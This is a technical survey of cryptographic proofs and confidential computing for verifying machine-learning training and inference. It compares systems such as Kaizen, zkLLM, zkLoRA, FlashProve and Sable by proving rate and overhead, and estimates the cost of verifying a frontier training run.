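Most early work on proofs of training dealt with simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Garg and colleagues benchmarked a logistic regression with 1,024 weights, one per feature, on a single pass over 262,144 records in 256 batches. The prover ran on one thread of a rented server with 512 GB of memory. The researchers attribute the high memory use to their implementation and expect a version that reads data from disk to run on a laptop.

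Garg and colleagues' proof simulates a calculation divided among 512 parties, each holding a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself. The prover commits to everything each party would have seen. The verifier then picks some of the parties at random and checks that what they saw fits an honest calculation. This technique, MPC-in-the-head, makes rounding and non-linear functions easy to prove, but its proofs grow with the size of the computation. The researchers keep the proofs smaller by using succinct proofs for the additions and multiplications. They also avoid elliptic curves.

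The part of the proof that depends on the model is 196 MB and takes 24 seconds to verify. The data checks take the prover about seven times as long to produce, but they are only 5.3 MB and take 2.5 seconds to verify. A third part sets up random numbers before any data arrive. The researchers did not implement this part and estimated only its size, at most 140 MB, so a complete proof would take the prover longer than the 70 minutes they measured.

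The verifier spends 26.5 seconds checking a training run that takes about one second. If the developer could share the data, the verifier could check the run faster by repeating it. The proof is useful here because it keeps the data and the model secret.

Prover time for the data checks grew somewhat faster than the dataset, increasing 93-fold when the number of records increased 64-fold, from 4,096 to 262,144. More passes over the same data would lower the overhead, because the prover runs the data checks only once. If the model-dependent part of the proving time grew in proportion to the number of passes, ten passes would take 10 seconds to run and about 8,900 seconds to prove. That is an overhead of about 890 times, compared with 4,200 times for one pass.

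### Separate steps of a neural network

Sun and colleagues trained a network with 10.5 million weights to classify the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Their prover ran on one NVIDIA A100 and took less than a second per training step, averaged over at least 16 steps that it handled together.

The table gives results for batches of 64 images. In the first row, the prover worked through the layers one by one, as older methods do. In the other rows, it combined matching operations from different layers.

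| Steps proved together | Proving time per step | Checking time per step | Data sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, layer by layer | 49 s | 46 s | 835 kB |
| 1 | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 282 kB |
| 4 | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 123 kB |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 62 kB |
| 256 | 0.84 s | 0.33 s | 15 kB |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 kB |

Checking a proof takes nearly as long as producing it unless the prover combines hundreds of steps. Sun and colleagues explain that the verifier's work is mostly sequential, so it gains little from a GPU. The formula for training compute gives 6 × 10.5×10⁶ × 64 ≈ 4×10⁹ FLOP per training step, which takes 0.4 milliseconds at 10¹³ FLOP per second. The fastest check in the table takes almost 500 times as long.

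Making 100 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 78,000 steps. Training would take half a minute on the assumed GPU. At the speeds in the last row, the prover would need 19 hours, and the verifier would receive 680 MB and spend about four hours checking it.

The linked commitments let these proofs cover a whole run, but the verifier still has to check every group of steps separately.

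### One proof for a whole run

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, uses recursion to give the verifier a single proof of the whole training run. The benchmark network is VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on batches of 16 images. Proving one training step took 22 minutes in the February 2024 version of the paper. Liang and colleagues give about 15 minutes per step for the same network, possibly from a later version.

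The formula 6 × N × D, with one image in place of one token, underestimates the arithmetic in a Kaizen step because VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which uses each weight at many positions in an image. The formula gives only about 10⁹ FLOP for a batch of 16 images. A layer-by-layer count, assuming images of 32 by 32 pixels, gives 153 million multiplications per image in the forward pass, or 306 million FLOP with additions included. The backward pass brings the total to about 920 million FLOP per image, or 1.5×10¹⁰ FLOP for the batch. The assumed image size fits the number of weights, since the usual VGG-11 for large photographs has more than 130 million.

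A GPU that sustains 10¹³ FLOP per second would run this step in 1.5 milliseconds. A 22-minute proof takes about 900,000 times as long, and a 15-minute proof takes about 600,000 times as long. Compared with a CPU that sustains 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the proofs take 9,000 and 6,000 times as long. One pass over a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 would take 3,125 steps, which the GPU would finish in about 5 seconds. Proving those steps would take 48 days at 22 minutes per step or 33 days at 15.

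In return, Kaizen's verifier does very little work. It receives 1.36 MB and finishes in a tenth of a second, however long the run. For 1,024 steps, Sun and colleagues' verifier receives 8.9 MB, about 6.5 times as much, and takes more than three minutes, even when the prover combines all the steps. For runs longer than about 70 steps, checking Kaizen's proof is also faster than repeating the training on the assumed GPU.

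SUMMER, the recursive system that Li and Fan built for recurrent networks, took 70.1 seconds to prove each training step for a network with 12 million weights. Each character in a batch adds about 6 × 12×10⁶ = 7.2×10⁷ FLOP, so the proving rate is roughly a million FLOP per second for each character in the batch. With more than 11 characters per step, SUMMER's proving rate would exceed Kaizen's at 22 minutes per step, and practical batches contain far more characters than that.

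Both papers also compare their systems with general-purpose recursion. Kaizen's 43-fold speedup implies that the general method would have needed 16 hours per step, while Li and Fan's 8.5-fold speedup implies about 10 minutes. These baselines differ by a factor of almost 100, although the networks have similar numbers of weights, so the speedups do not show which system is faster.

### Fine-tuning with most weights frozen

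Proofs for much larger models exist only for fine-tuning that leaves nearly all the weights unchanged. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved LoRA steps for six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They have also presented the system as VeriLoRA. Each proof covers one complete step, including the forward pass through the frozen weights. The added matrices modify only the value projection in each layer's attention mechanism.

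The experiments used C4, a large collection of English text, with one sample per batch. The prover ran on an A100 with 80 GB of memory, in a server with 192 CPU cores. Proving a step took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for OPT-13B, the slowest.

Those figures leave out the time to commit to the intermediate values, which Liao and colleagues report separately as 156 seconds for the smallest model and 554 seconds for OPT-13B. Both exceed the corresponding proving times, so the proving times cannot include them. A complete step therefore took about 278 seconds for the smallest model and 803 seconds for OPT-13B. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about 250 seconds per step for OPT-13B, less than a third of the total.

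Commitment time depended on the model's design as well as its size. LLaMA-2 13B took 304 seconds, little more than half as long as OPT-13B. Checking a step took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds, and the commitments filled 136 to 233 MB. Peak GPU memory stayed below 80 GB. The 2,573 to 3,920 GB of GPU memory that Liao and colleagues report is the sum of what all the layers used one after another.

The experiment timed single training steps and did not use recursion to merge their proofs. Proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning run of OPT-13B would take more than nine days. The verifier would receive 233 GB of commitments and need about an hour to check the proofs.

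Freezing the original weights saves arithmetic as well as commitments. The backward pass still sends gradients through every layer, but it does not compute gradients for the frozen weights. A LoRA step therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N. Assuming 512 tokens per sample, a step for OPT-13B takes 4 × 1.3×10¹⁰ × 512 ≈ 2.7×10¹³ FLOP.

Proving a step that updates all 13 billion weights would probably take much longer. Sun and colleagues needed 0.83 seconds per step for a network of 10.5 million weights, even with small batches and many steps combined. At that rate per weight, 13 billion weights would take about 17 minutes, which is longer than the whole LoRA step, and the activations of a large language model would add more time.

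*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also restricts training to a small set of weights, but its proof covers more facts about the run. An accepted proof rules out samples the data policy forbids, violations of data quotas, skipped or reordered updates, and changes to hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The proof hides the training examples, gradients and optimizer state. The arithmetic only has to be correct within stated tolerances for rounding and approximation.

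### Audits and other narrower claims

A verifier often wants to know something about the data or the model that a proof of training alone doesn't show. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, which uses separate proofs for training and auditing. The developer publishes hashes of the data and weights, then proves that it trained a model of known architecture on that data. An auditor then chooses a function of the data and weights, and the developer proves the function's result. Both proofs include a hash of the final weights, so the developer cannot train one model and have another audited.

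ZkAudit takes its randomness from a public source of timestamped random bits, which stops the developer from choosing a favourable order for the data. It reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated data.

The training proof is likely to account for most of the prover's work. An audit that runs the finished model once on every training example would need only a forward pass for each, which is a third of the arithmetic in one pass of training. If training took ten passes, the audit would involve a thirtieth as much arithmetic as the training proof. The developer could also reuse the training proof for later audits.

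Proving that a model was trained with differential privacy requires computation at every training step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that such a proof can show that the program limited the size of each example's gradient and added the promised noise. According to Liang and colleagues, these proofs can take on the order of 100 hours even on CIFAR-10.

Liang and colleagues' own system avoids the overhead of proving training by proving only the loss of a finished model. The benchmarked operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second for a sequence of 512 tokens. The larger model's forward pass on such a sequence takes about 1.3×10¹³ FLOP, which gives a proving rate of 10¹¹ FLOP per second. This is higher than any rate for a proof of training, but the benchmark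 measured the main components separately and did not time a complete proof.

### Proving rates and overheads

For the systems that do prove training, the proving rate also gives the prover overhead on any machine:

overhead = S ÷ R,

where S is the speed at which the machine would run the training and R is the proving rate, both in FLOP per second. The table uses a GPU at 10¹³ and a CPU at 10¹¹. For Garg and colleagues, each record needs two operations per weight for the prediction and two for the gradient, so the whole run takes about 1.1×10⁹ FLOP. The LoRA rows assume 512 tokens per step and include the commitments. The table omits SUMMER because its rate depends on the number of characters in a batch.

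| Proof | FLOP covered | Prover time | Proving rate, FLOP/s | Overhead, GPU | Overhead, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, without data checks | 1.1×10⁹ | 518 s | 2.1×10⁶ | 4,800,000 | 48,000 |
| Garg and colleagues, with data checks | 1.1×10⁹ | 4,208 s | 2.6×10⁵ | 39,000,000 | 390,000 |
| Kaizen, at 22 minutes | 1.5×10¹⁰ | 1,320 s | 1.1×10⁷ | 900,000 | 9,000 |
| Kaizen, at 15 minutes | 1.5×10¹⁰ | 900 s | 1.6×10⁷ | 600,000 | 6,000 |
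| Sun and colleagues, one step alone, 64 images | 4.0×10⁹ | 6.2 s | 6.5×10⁸ | 15,000 | 150 |
| Sun and colleagues, 16 steps together, 16 images each | 1.0×10⁹ per step | 0.83 s per step | 1.2×10⁹ | 8,200 | 82 |
| Sun and colleagues, 16 steps together, 64 images each | 4.0×10⁹ per step | 0.84 s per step | 4.8×10⁹ | 2,100 | 21 |
| Liao and colleagues, 3 billion parameters, LoRA | 6.1×10¹² | 278 s | 2.2×10¹⁰ | 450 | 5 |
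| Liao and colleagues, 13 billion parameters, LoRA | 2.7×10¹³ | 803 s | 3.3×10¹⁰ | 300 | 3 |

The GPU speed of 10¹³ FLOP per second is far below what an A100 can reach, but it is reasonable for the small networks, whose matrices are too small to keep a large GPU busy. A language model with 13 billion parameters uses the same GPU much more efficiently. If the A100 sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on it, the overhead in the last row would be 3,000 instead of 300. The speed is too high for Garg and colleagues' model, because no GPU would reach 10¹³ FLOP per second on a logistic regression. Their measured training time of one second implies about 10⁹ FLOP per second on one CPU core, so their ratios of 518 and 4,200 are more informative than those in the table.

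Kaizen's overhead on the GPU is close to an earlier estimate of about 500,000 for proofs of training, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. Sun and colleagues' best result is almost 300 times lower than Kaizen's overhead at 15 minutes per step, so no single figure can describe the overhead of proofs of training in general.

### Where the differences come from

Batch size alone changed Sun and colleagues' proving rate by a factor of four. Model size had a similar effect in Liao and colleagues' tests, where OPT-13B had more than four times as many parameters as the smallest model but its step took only 2.9 times as long to prove. The highest rates in the table therefore partly reflect large matrices and do not necessarily indicate a better proof system.

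Kaizen can be compared more closely with Sun and colleagues' system because their networks have about the same number of weights. With 16 images per batch, Kaizen took 1,320 seconds to prove a training step and Sun and colleagues' system took 0.83 seconds, a ratio of about 1,600. Kaizen's network, VGG-11, does about 15 times as much arithmetic per image, so Sun and colleagues' system was roughly 110 times faster for the same amount of arithmetic.

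Much of that factor comes from combining steps. When Sun and colleagues proved each step alone, each proof took 6.0 seconds, which narrows the gap in proving rates to a factor of about 15. Kaizen also has to prove the recursion, and the two systems use different commitments and hardware. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes, which would require running both systems on the same network and machine.

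The type of network affects the proof as well as the arithmetic. Sun and colleagues' network needs only matrix products and ReLU, with a squared-error loss. Liao and colleagues have to prove softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They split each softmax input into five pieces and use a lookup for each. Li and Fan's recurrent network uses the same weights at every character, so their proof has to add up the gradients from each use.

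These experiments also differ from large language model training in their optimizer. Kaizen proves mini-batch gradient descent, while language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other. This hardly slows ordinary training, but a proof would need commitments to two more numbers per weight at every step, along with a division and a square root for each weight.

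## The largest models each method has handled

When researchers report that a method works for a model of a certain size, they may have applied it to running the trained model, fine-tuning it, executing some steps of its training, or training it from scratch to the end. These take very different amounts of computation, even for the same model. Running Llama 2 13B on a text of 2,048 tokens takes about 5×10¹³ FLOP. A training step on 4 million tokens, the batch size Meta used, takes about 3×10¹⁷. The complete training run covered 2 trillion tokens and took about 1.6×10²³ FLOP, three billion times as much as processing the 2,048-token text.

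Confidential computing has reached at least 671 billion parameters for running a model and about 43 billion for training steps. Proofs have reached 401 billion parameters for running a model, but only about 12 million for training steps that update every weight.

### Serving models in confidential mode

Phala's catalogue page *DeepSeek* lists DeepSeek R1 0528, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The provider Tinfoil runs it in a GPU TEE, and the listing offers customers a signature and an attestation. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 GB. This is more than the 640 GB on eight H100s but would fit in the 1,128 GB on eight H200s, and NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode can place all eight in one confidential virtual machine.

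Operators serve models at least as large as DeepSeek R1 this way, and some may run larger ones without listing them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* puts today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so R1 is within that range but not at the top. The largest model discussed so far with a measured slowdown is the 397-billion-parameter one that NVIDIA tested on the B300. The ranking also depends on whether one counts total parameters or only those used for each token. The dense 72-billion-parameter model in the B200 benchmark is only a ninth of R1's size but does about twice as much arithmetic per token.

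Attestation doesn't necessarily show customers which model a server is running. Anthropic describes the attestation document as signed evidence that the TEE is running the expected code, but the weights are often loaded after that check. In the procedure NVIDIA describes, the virtual machine passes attestation, usually once at startup, and then receives secrets such as the key that decrypts the model. To know which weights produced an answer, a customer therefore needs the attested program to hash the weights and report the hash.

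Alibaba Cloud's tutorial *Build measured LLM inference environment on a heterogeneous confidential computing instance* sets up DeepSeek-R1 on a server with an Intel TDX virtual machine and a confidential GPU, and clients verify this environment before they send sensitive data. The tutorial uses Ollama, a program for running open models, which distributes "DeepSeek-R1" in sizes from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, so the name alone doesn't establish the model's size. Even if the customer verifies the exact weights, the server's attestation is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained them.

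### Fine-tuning and pretraining in confidential mode

There is much less public evidence for training. In the largest fine-tuning experiment described so far, Tan and colleagues applied LoRA to OPT-30B on one confidential H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports the largest training steps, which used a dense model with 41 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion on one server with eight B200s.

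Both experiments were performance tests. They show that training software runs in confidential mode at this scale, but they timed only a few steps, a tiny part of a training run. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For the 41-billion-parameter model, this means 820 billion tokens and 2×10²³ FLOP. If each B200 sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (an assumed speed), the server would need about 290 days. A developer would want to spread such a run over many servers, but there appear to be no published measurements for that setting.

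None of these benchmarks or operators' documents describes a model pretrained from start to finish in confidential mode, so the largest complete run, by parameters, tokens or FLOP, is not established. Some developer may well have done one privately, since a company can use confidential mode to hide its weights from a cloud provider without telling anyone.

Such a run would be confidential, but outsiders could check it only if the developer also released the program's source code, the attestation reports and a certificate like GOAT's that lists the hashes of the dataset and the final weights. They could then hash the released weights and compare the result with the certificate. If the weights are secret, an auditor or an attested server that answers customers' queries could use the same hash to identify them. It is also not established whether anyone has issued such a certificate for pretraining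 a large language model, and the speed tests above did not require one.

### Proofs of inference in 2024 and 2025

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presented the first zero-knowledge proof system built specifically for large language models. Its largest inference test was LLaMA-2 13B on 2,048 tokens. One A100 with 40 GB of memory took 803 seconds to prove this forward pass. The proof was 188 kB and took about 4 seconds to check.

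The 803 seconds leave out the commitment to the weights, which took another 986 seconds but can serve any number of queries.

To support many kinds of model, *ZKTorch* converts ordinary model files into basic operations that it can prove. It covered every model in the Edge category of MLPerf, a standard benchmark suite. On a CPU server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory, it took 2,646 seconds to prove LLaMA-2 7B on one token and 1,398 seconds to prove GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on two tokens. *zkLLM* needed 0.39 seconds per token for a model almost twice the size of LLaMA-2 7B. Much of the difference comes from zkLLM's use of a GPU and a longer text, which spreads the work of handling the weights over 2,048 tokens. ZKTorch's result shows that its prover can handle a 7-billion-parameter model, but gives little indication of how fast it could prove a useful amount of text.

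ZKTorch's other results show that parameter count is a poor predictor of proving time. ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters, took 6,270 seconds, more than twice as long as LLaMA-2 7B. 3D-UNet, a medical imaging network with 19 million parameters, took 6.6 days. Both are convolutional networks, which do far more arithmetic per weight than a language model processing one token.

Proof systems also improved quickly on small models. ZKTorch generated a proof for GPT-2 in 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for its predecessor on the same hardware. zkGPT took 21.8 seconds on a different CPU server, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

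### The systems of 2026

The largest model with a published proving rate is Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, proves it on one H100 at about 111 tokens per second (Solberg 2026, *Sable*). It handles texts of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, so one batch takes about 220 seconds. The proofs hide the weights and take up about 18.8 MB per request.

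By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one output token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve's proving time is about 72 times the per-GPU time an ordinary server with eight H100s needs to read the same text.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves replies from a dense model, Qwen2.5-32B. On one RTX PRO 6000, proving took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384, or 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's own serving program. The proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents to generate at public GPU prices, is 135 MiB, and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core. It covers the whole reply, including how the model chose each token and when it stopped.

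Sable's proofs reveal a few values from the computation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

Both systems prove an integer version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve starts from a third-party release of Maverick with 4-bit weights, and its integer version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Such differences can be harmless to users. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models, for example, scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. But the proof covers the computation that was actually run for users only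 if the operator also serves the integer version.

The number of active parameters is also an imperfect guide to proving time. Sable took 121.8 seconds to prove Qwen3-32B on 4,096 tokens and 84.7 seconds to prove Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a tenth as many weights per token. FlashProve exploits this sparsity better, taking 6 to 11 times less time per active parameter than Sable takes for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

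Three other results are harder to place:

- **Attestable**, a vendor, reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. This would be faster than Sable for a model of similar size. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company had not named its proof system by 12 August 2026, which makes it impossible to review whether a dishonest prover could cheat.
- **A sampled proof of Llama-2-70B**, which Song describes, covered 5 of the model's 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds and was not zero-knowledge. Only three of the five were randomly chosen internal blocks, so if a single internal block were wrong, the proof would have about a 2% chance of catching it.
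- **ZK-DeepSeek** is a DeepSeek model that *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) translates into provable form. DeepSeek's largest models are bigger than Maverick, so FlashProve's lead is in measured proving speed and not necessarily in the size of model that somebody has translated.

Song's own system also samples, checking randomly chosen parts of the floating-point computation the server actually ran rather than an integer version of it. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. The largest model for which Song reports a full set of samples has 0.6 billion parameters.

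A large parameter count in a proof can also mislead. If the weights are secret, many of them could be zero or follow a simple pattern, letting the prover run a nominally huge model with little computation. Song describes a 2026 paper by Gong, Liu and Li that demonstrates this attack. The proof remains correct, because the committed weights did produce the output, but it is poor evidence of how much computation went into the answer, let alone into training.

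### The demonstrated scale side by side

The table combines the results above with the training proofs from the previous section. FLOP figures use 2N per token for inference and leave out attention.

| Achievement | Method | Model and source | Work covered | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trained model | Confidential computing | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active (Phala) | Commercial service | GPU TEE |
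| | Proof | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, 16 billion active (FlashProve, in Solberg) | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, 8×10¹⁴ FLOP | One H100, 220 s |
| | Proof, not zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B (Solberg) | 16,384 tokens, 10¹⁵ FLOP | One RTX PRO 6000, 398 s |
| | Proof | LLaMA-2 13B (*zkLLM*) | 2,048 tokens, 5×10¹³ FLOP | One A100, 803 s |
| | Proof | LLaMA-2 7B (*ZKTorch*) | 1 token, 1.4×10¹⁰ FLOP | CPU server, 2,646 s |
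| Fine-tuning | Confidential computing | OPT-30B with LoRA (Tan and colleagues) | Speed test | One H100 |
| | Proof | OPT-13B with LoRA (Liao and colleagues) | One step, 3×10¹³ FLOP | One A100, 803 s |
| Some training steps | Confidential computing | 41 billion, dense, and 43 billion, mixture of experts (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*) | Speed test | Eight B200s |
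| | Proof | 10.5 million weights (Sun and colleagues) | 1,024 steps, 4×10¹² FLOP | One A100, 15 minutes |
| Complete training | Confidential computing | Not established | | |
| | Proof | Logistic regression, 1,024 weights (Garg and colleagues) | One pass over 262,144 records, 10⁹ FLOP | One CPU thread, 70 minutes |

The two times of 803 seconds are a coincidence. The last row is complete in that its proof covers the entire run, although Garg and colleagues did not implement one preparatory part.

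For training steps, Li and Fan's recurrent network, with 12 million weights, is slightly larger than Sun and colleagues' model, but Sun and colleagues proved many more steps together. Their 1,024 steps amount to 1.3 passes over CIFAR-10, which could count as a very short training run. For fine-tuning, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists this result without a model size, so it can't be ranked by size.

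Summaries sometimes confuse proving a single training step with proving a training run. *VeriLoRA* describes Sun and colleagues' system as proving an epoch, a full pass over the data, in under a minute. But the system's project page, the University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives one minute for a single update. With 64 images per batch, an epoch of CIFAR-10 has 782 updates. Even at the later speed of 0.84 seconds per update, proving them all would take about 11 minutes.

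### Why inference records do not carry over to training

The largest model whose inference anyone has proved is more than 30,000 times the size of the largest network whose full training steps anyone has proved. Part of the gap may reflect where researchers have put their effort, since FlashProve and Sable are much newer than most of the training systems. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than *zkLLM*, and some of its techniques would probably speed up training proofs too. But proving training also requires work that proving inference does not.

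The most obvious reason that training is harder to prove than inference is the backward pass, which adds arithmetic and gives the prover more values to store. *zkLLM* proved a 13-billion-parameter model's forward pass with 23 GB of GPU memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving a LoRA step at the same size exceeded the memory of a 40 GB GPU and needed one with 80 GB.

In the *zkLLM* tests, OPT-13B had 104 times as many parameters as OPT-125M. Proving a forward pass took only 10 times as long, but committing to the weights took 108 times as long. An inference service commits to the weights once, but full training needs new commitments at every step. At the speed measured for LLaMA-2 13B, committing to the new weights of 1,000 steps would take more than 11 days.

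LoRA avoids most of this work, so its results do not show that full training can be proved for models of the same size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that the work of opening the commitment to the frozen weights stayed almost constant as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, so the work per token fell.

An inference prover may also need to be redesigned to handle the larger sums that occur in training. Sable gets much of its speed from using a small finite field, with a prime p of about 2³¹. Every sum has to stay below p, because a sum that wraps around could make a false result look correct. In a forward pass, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers reaches at most 2²⁹, which fits. But the gradient for a weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, and with 2²⁰ tokens, about a million, it could reach 2³⁴. The prover could split the sum into smaller pieces, but it would then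 have to prove that it combined them correctly.

A training step also processes more text. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a step on a million tokens takes 1.9×10¹⁷ FLOP, about 700 times as much as the 4,096-token forward pass that Sable proved in 92.5 seconds. If the backward pass were as efficient to prove as the forward pass, one GPU would need about 19 hours to prove the step, not counting the commitments to the new weights.

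Training Llama 2 13B took about 500,000 steps. Proving only a random sample of them would save most of the work, and *VeriLoRA* describes an early system, VeriML, that did this for linear models and shallow networks. But a developer who wanted to pass off other weights as the result of the run would need to falsify only one step, and a sample of 1,000 steps would have a 0.2% chance of including it.

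## What the figures imply for a frontier training run

The largest publicly known training run is Grok 4's, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each sustaining 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would need about 145 days for a run of that size. Confidential mode would probably add weeks. Proving every step at the best rate so far for full training would occupy the same cluster for about 33,000 years.

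Other frontier runs may be smaller or larger. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the cluster 29 days. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will need about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 14 months. The ratios below apply to all these runs.

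### What a slowdown costs

The table gives the cost of three slowdowns for the 5×10²⁶ FLOP run. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $700 million without any slowdown.

| Slowdown | Time on 100,000 GPUs | Extra GPU-years | Extra cost | GPUs needed to finish in 145 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 5% more time | 152 days | 2,000 | $35 million | 105,000 |
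| 30% more time | 188 days | 12,000 | $210 million | 130,000 |
| 8 times as long | 3.2 years | 277,000 | $4.9 billion | 800,000 |

Nobody has published a slowdown as low as 5% for training on several GPUs with every link encrypted. The server with eight B200s took 11 to 24% longer, which would add 16 to 35 days to this run. Traffic between servers would add more, so 30% is a reasonable planning figure, though the slowdown could be higher. Hopper's unencrypted NVLink might bring the slowdown closer to 5%, but it would also provide weaker evidence.

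The eightfold slowdown is close to the average that Lee and colleagues found when they emulated four GPUs with encryption in software. To make up for it, a developer would need 700,000 extra GPUs, about the capacity of the largest data centre Epoch AI tracks, which cost $35 billion to build. No developer would accept this, so confidential training at the frontier depends on links that encrypt in hardware.

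A developer that trains in confidential mode with the same cluster and deadline gets less training done. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Against competitors whose compute grows at that rate, a 5% slowdown puts the developer 11 days behind, a 30% slowdown two months, and an eightfold slowdown more than 15 months.

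A developer could instead let the run take longer. Epoch AI finds that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers have been willing to wait for a better model. Confidential mode lengthens the run without improving the model. If runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI suggests, developers could use more chips instead. They would then need extra GPUs to make up for any slowdown from confidential mode.

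### Proving every step

Sun and colleagues' 2023 system still appears to have the highest proving rate among systems that prove updates to every weight, at 4.8×10⁹ FLOP per second on one A100. At that rate, proving the frontier run would take 3.3 billion GPU-years, or 83,000 times as long as the training. The table applies the same calculation to systems that prove less than full training.

| System | What it proves | Proving rate, FLOP/s | GPU-years for the run | Multiple of training time |
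|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Training steps, all weights | 4.8×10⁹ | 3.3 billion | 83,000 |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA steps | 3.3×10¹⁰ | 480 million | 12,000 |
| Liang and colleagues | Main parts of a forward pass | 10¹¹ | 160 million | 4,000 |
| Solberg | Forward pass, not zero-knowledge | 2.6×10¹² | 6 million | 150 |
| FlashProve | Forward pass | 3.6×10¹² | 4.4 million | 110 |

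The last four rows are hypothetical, since none of those systems can prove a full training step. They show what might be possible if a system could prove all of training as efficiently as these prove their part of it. Even at FlashProve's rate, 100,000 GPUs would need 44 years to prove the run.

The overhead of 83,000 is 40 times the 2,100 calculated earlier for the same system because ordinary training runs faster here, at 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, compared with an assumed 10¹³ on the small network. The prover is no slower. A frontier model keeps the GPU's tensor cores busy, but the prover can't use them, so the overhead rises as training makes better use of the GPU.

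The proving rate for a 10-million-weight network gives only a rough estimate of the overhead for a frontier model. The overhead could be lower because frontier batches are much larger, and Sun and colleagues' proving rate rose almost in proportion to batch size. The commitments to activations limit this gain, but a batch of 64 images is probably far from that limit.

Attention, which Sun and colleagues' network lacks, could raise the overhead. In Liang and colleagues' tests on texts of 512 tokens, softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time. Most of the softmax work is in attention, where the model scores every pair of tokens. A text of 8,192 tokens has 16 times as many scores per token. The optimizer, floating-point rounding and the recursion needed for a single final proof would also add work.

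These effects could easily change the estimate by a factor of ten. Even if they made the proof ten times faster, it would still take more than 8,000 times as long as the training.

### Proving a random sample of steps

A verifier could accept proofs of only some training steps. If the run has a million steps, each one takes 5×10²⁰ FLOP, or 12.5 seconds on the cluster. The developer commits to the data and the resulting weights at every step. The verifier then picks steps at random, and the developer proves those.

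If a fraction f of the steps is false, the chance that k random samples miss all of them is

(1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier samples 300 steps at random, the probability that it misses every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so it catches the developer with a probability of about 95%.

The proofs cover 0.03% of the run. If proving a step takes 100,000 times as much computation as running it, they take 30 times as much computation as the whole training run. At 1,000 times, they would take 30% as much, and at FlashProve's 110 times, about 3%. Sampled proofs would therefore add less overhead than confidential mode if a system could prove training steps as efficiently as FlashProve proves inference. At Sun and colleagues' rate, proving a single step would take 3,300 GPU-years.

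Rarer cheating mostly escapes:

| False steps in a million | Chance that 300 samples catch one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 |

The lower rows matter because falsifying even a few steps can change the model substantially. At this scale, a hundred steps process billions of tokens, which may well be enough to teach a model something its developer wants to hide. A single false step is enough to replace the weights with another model's.

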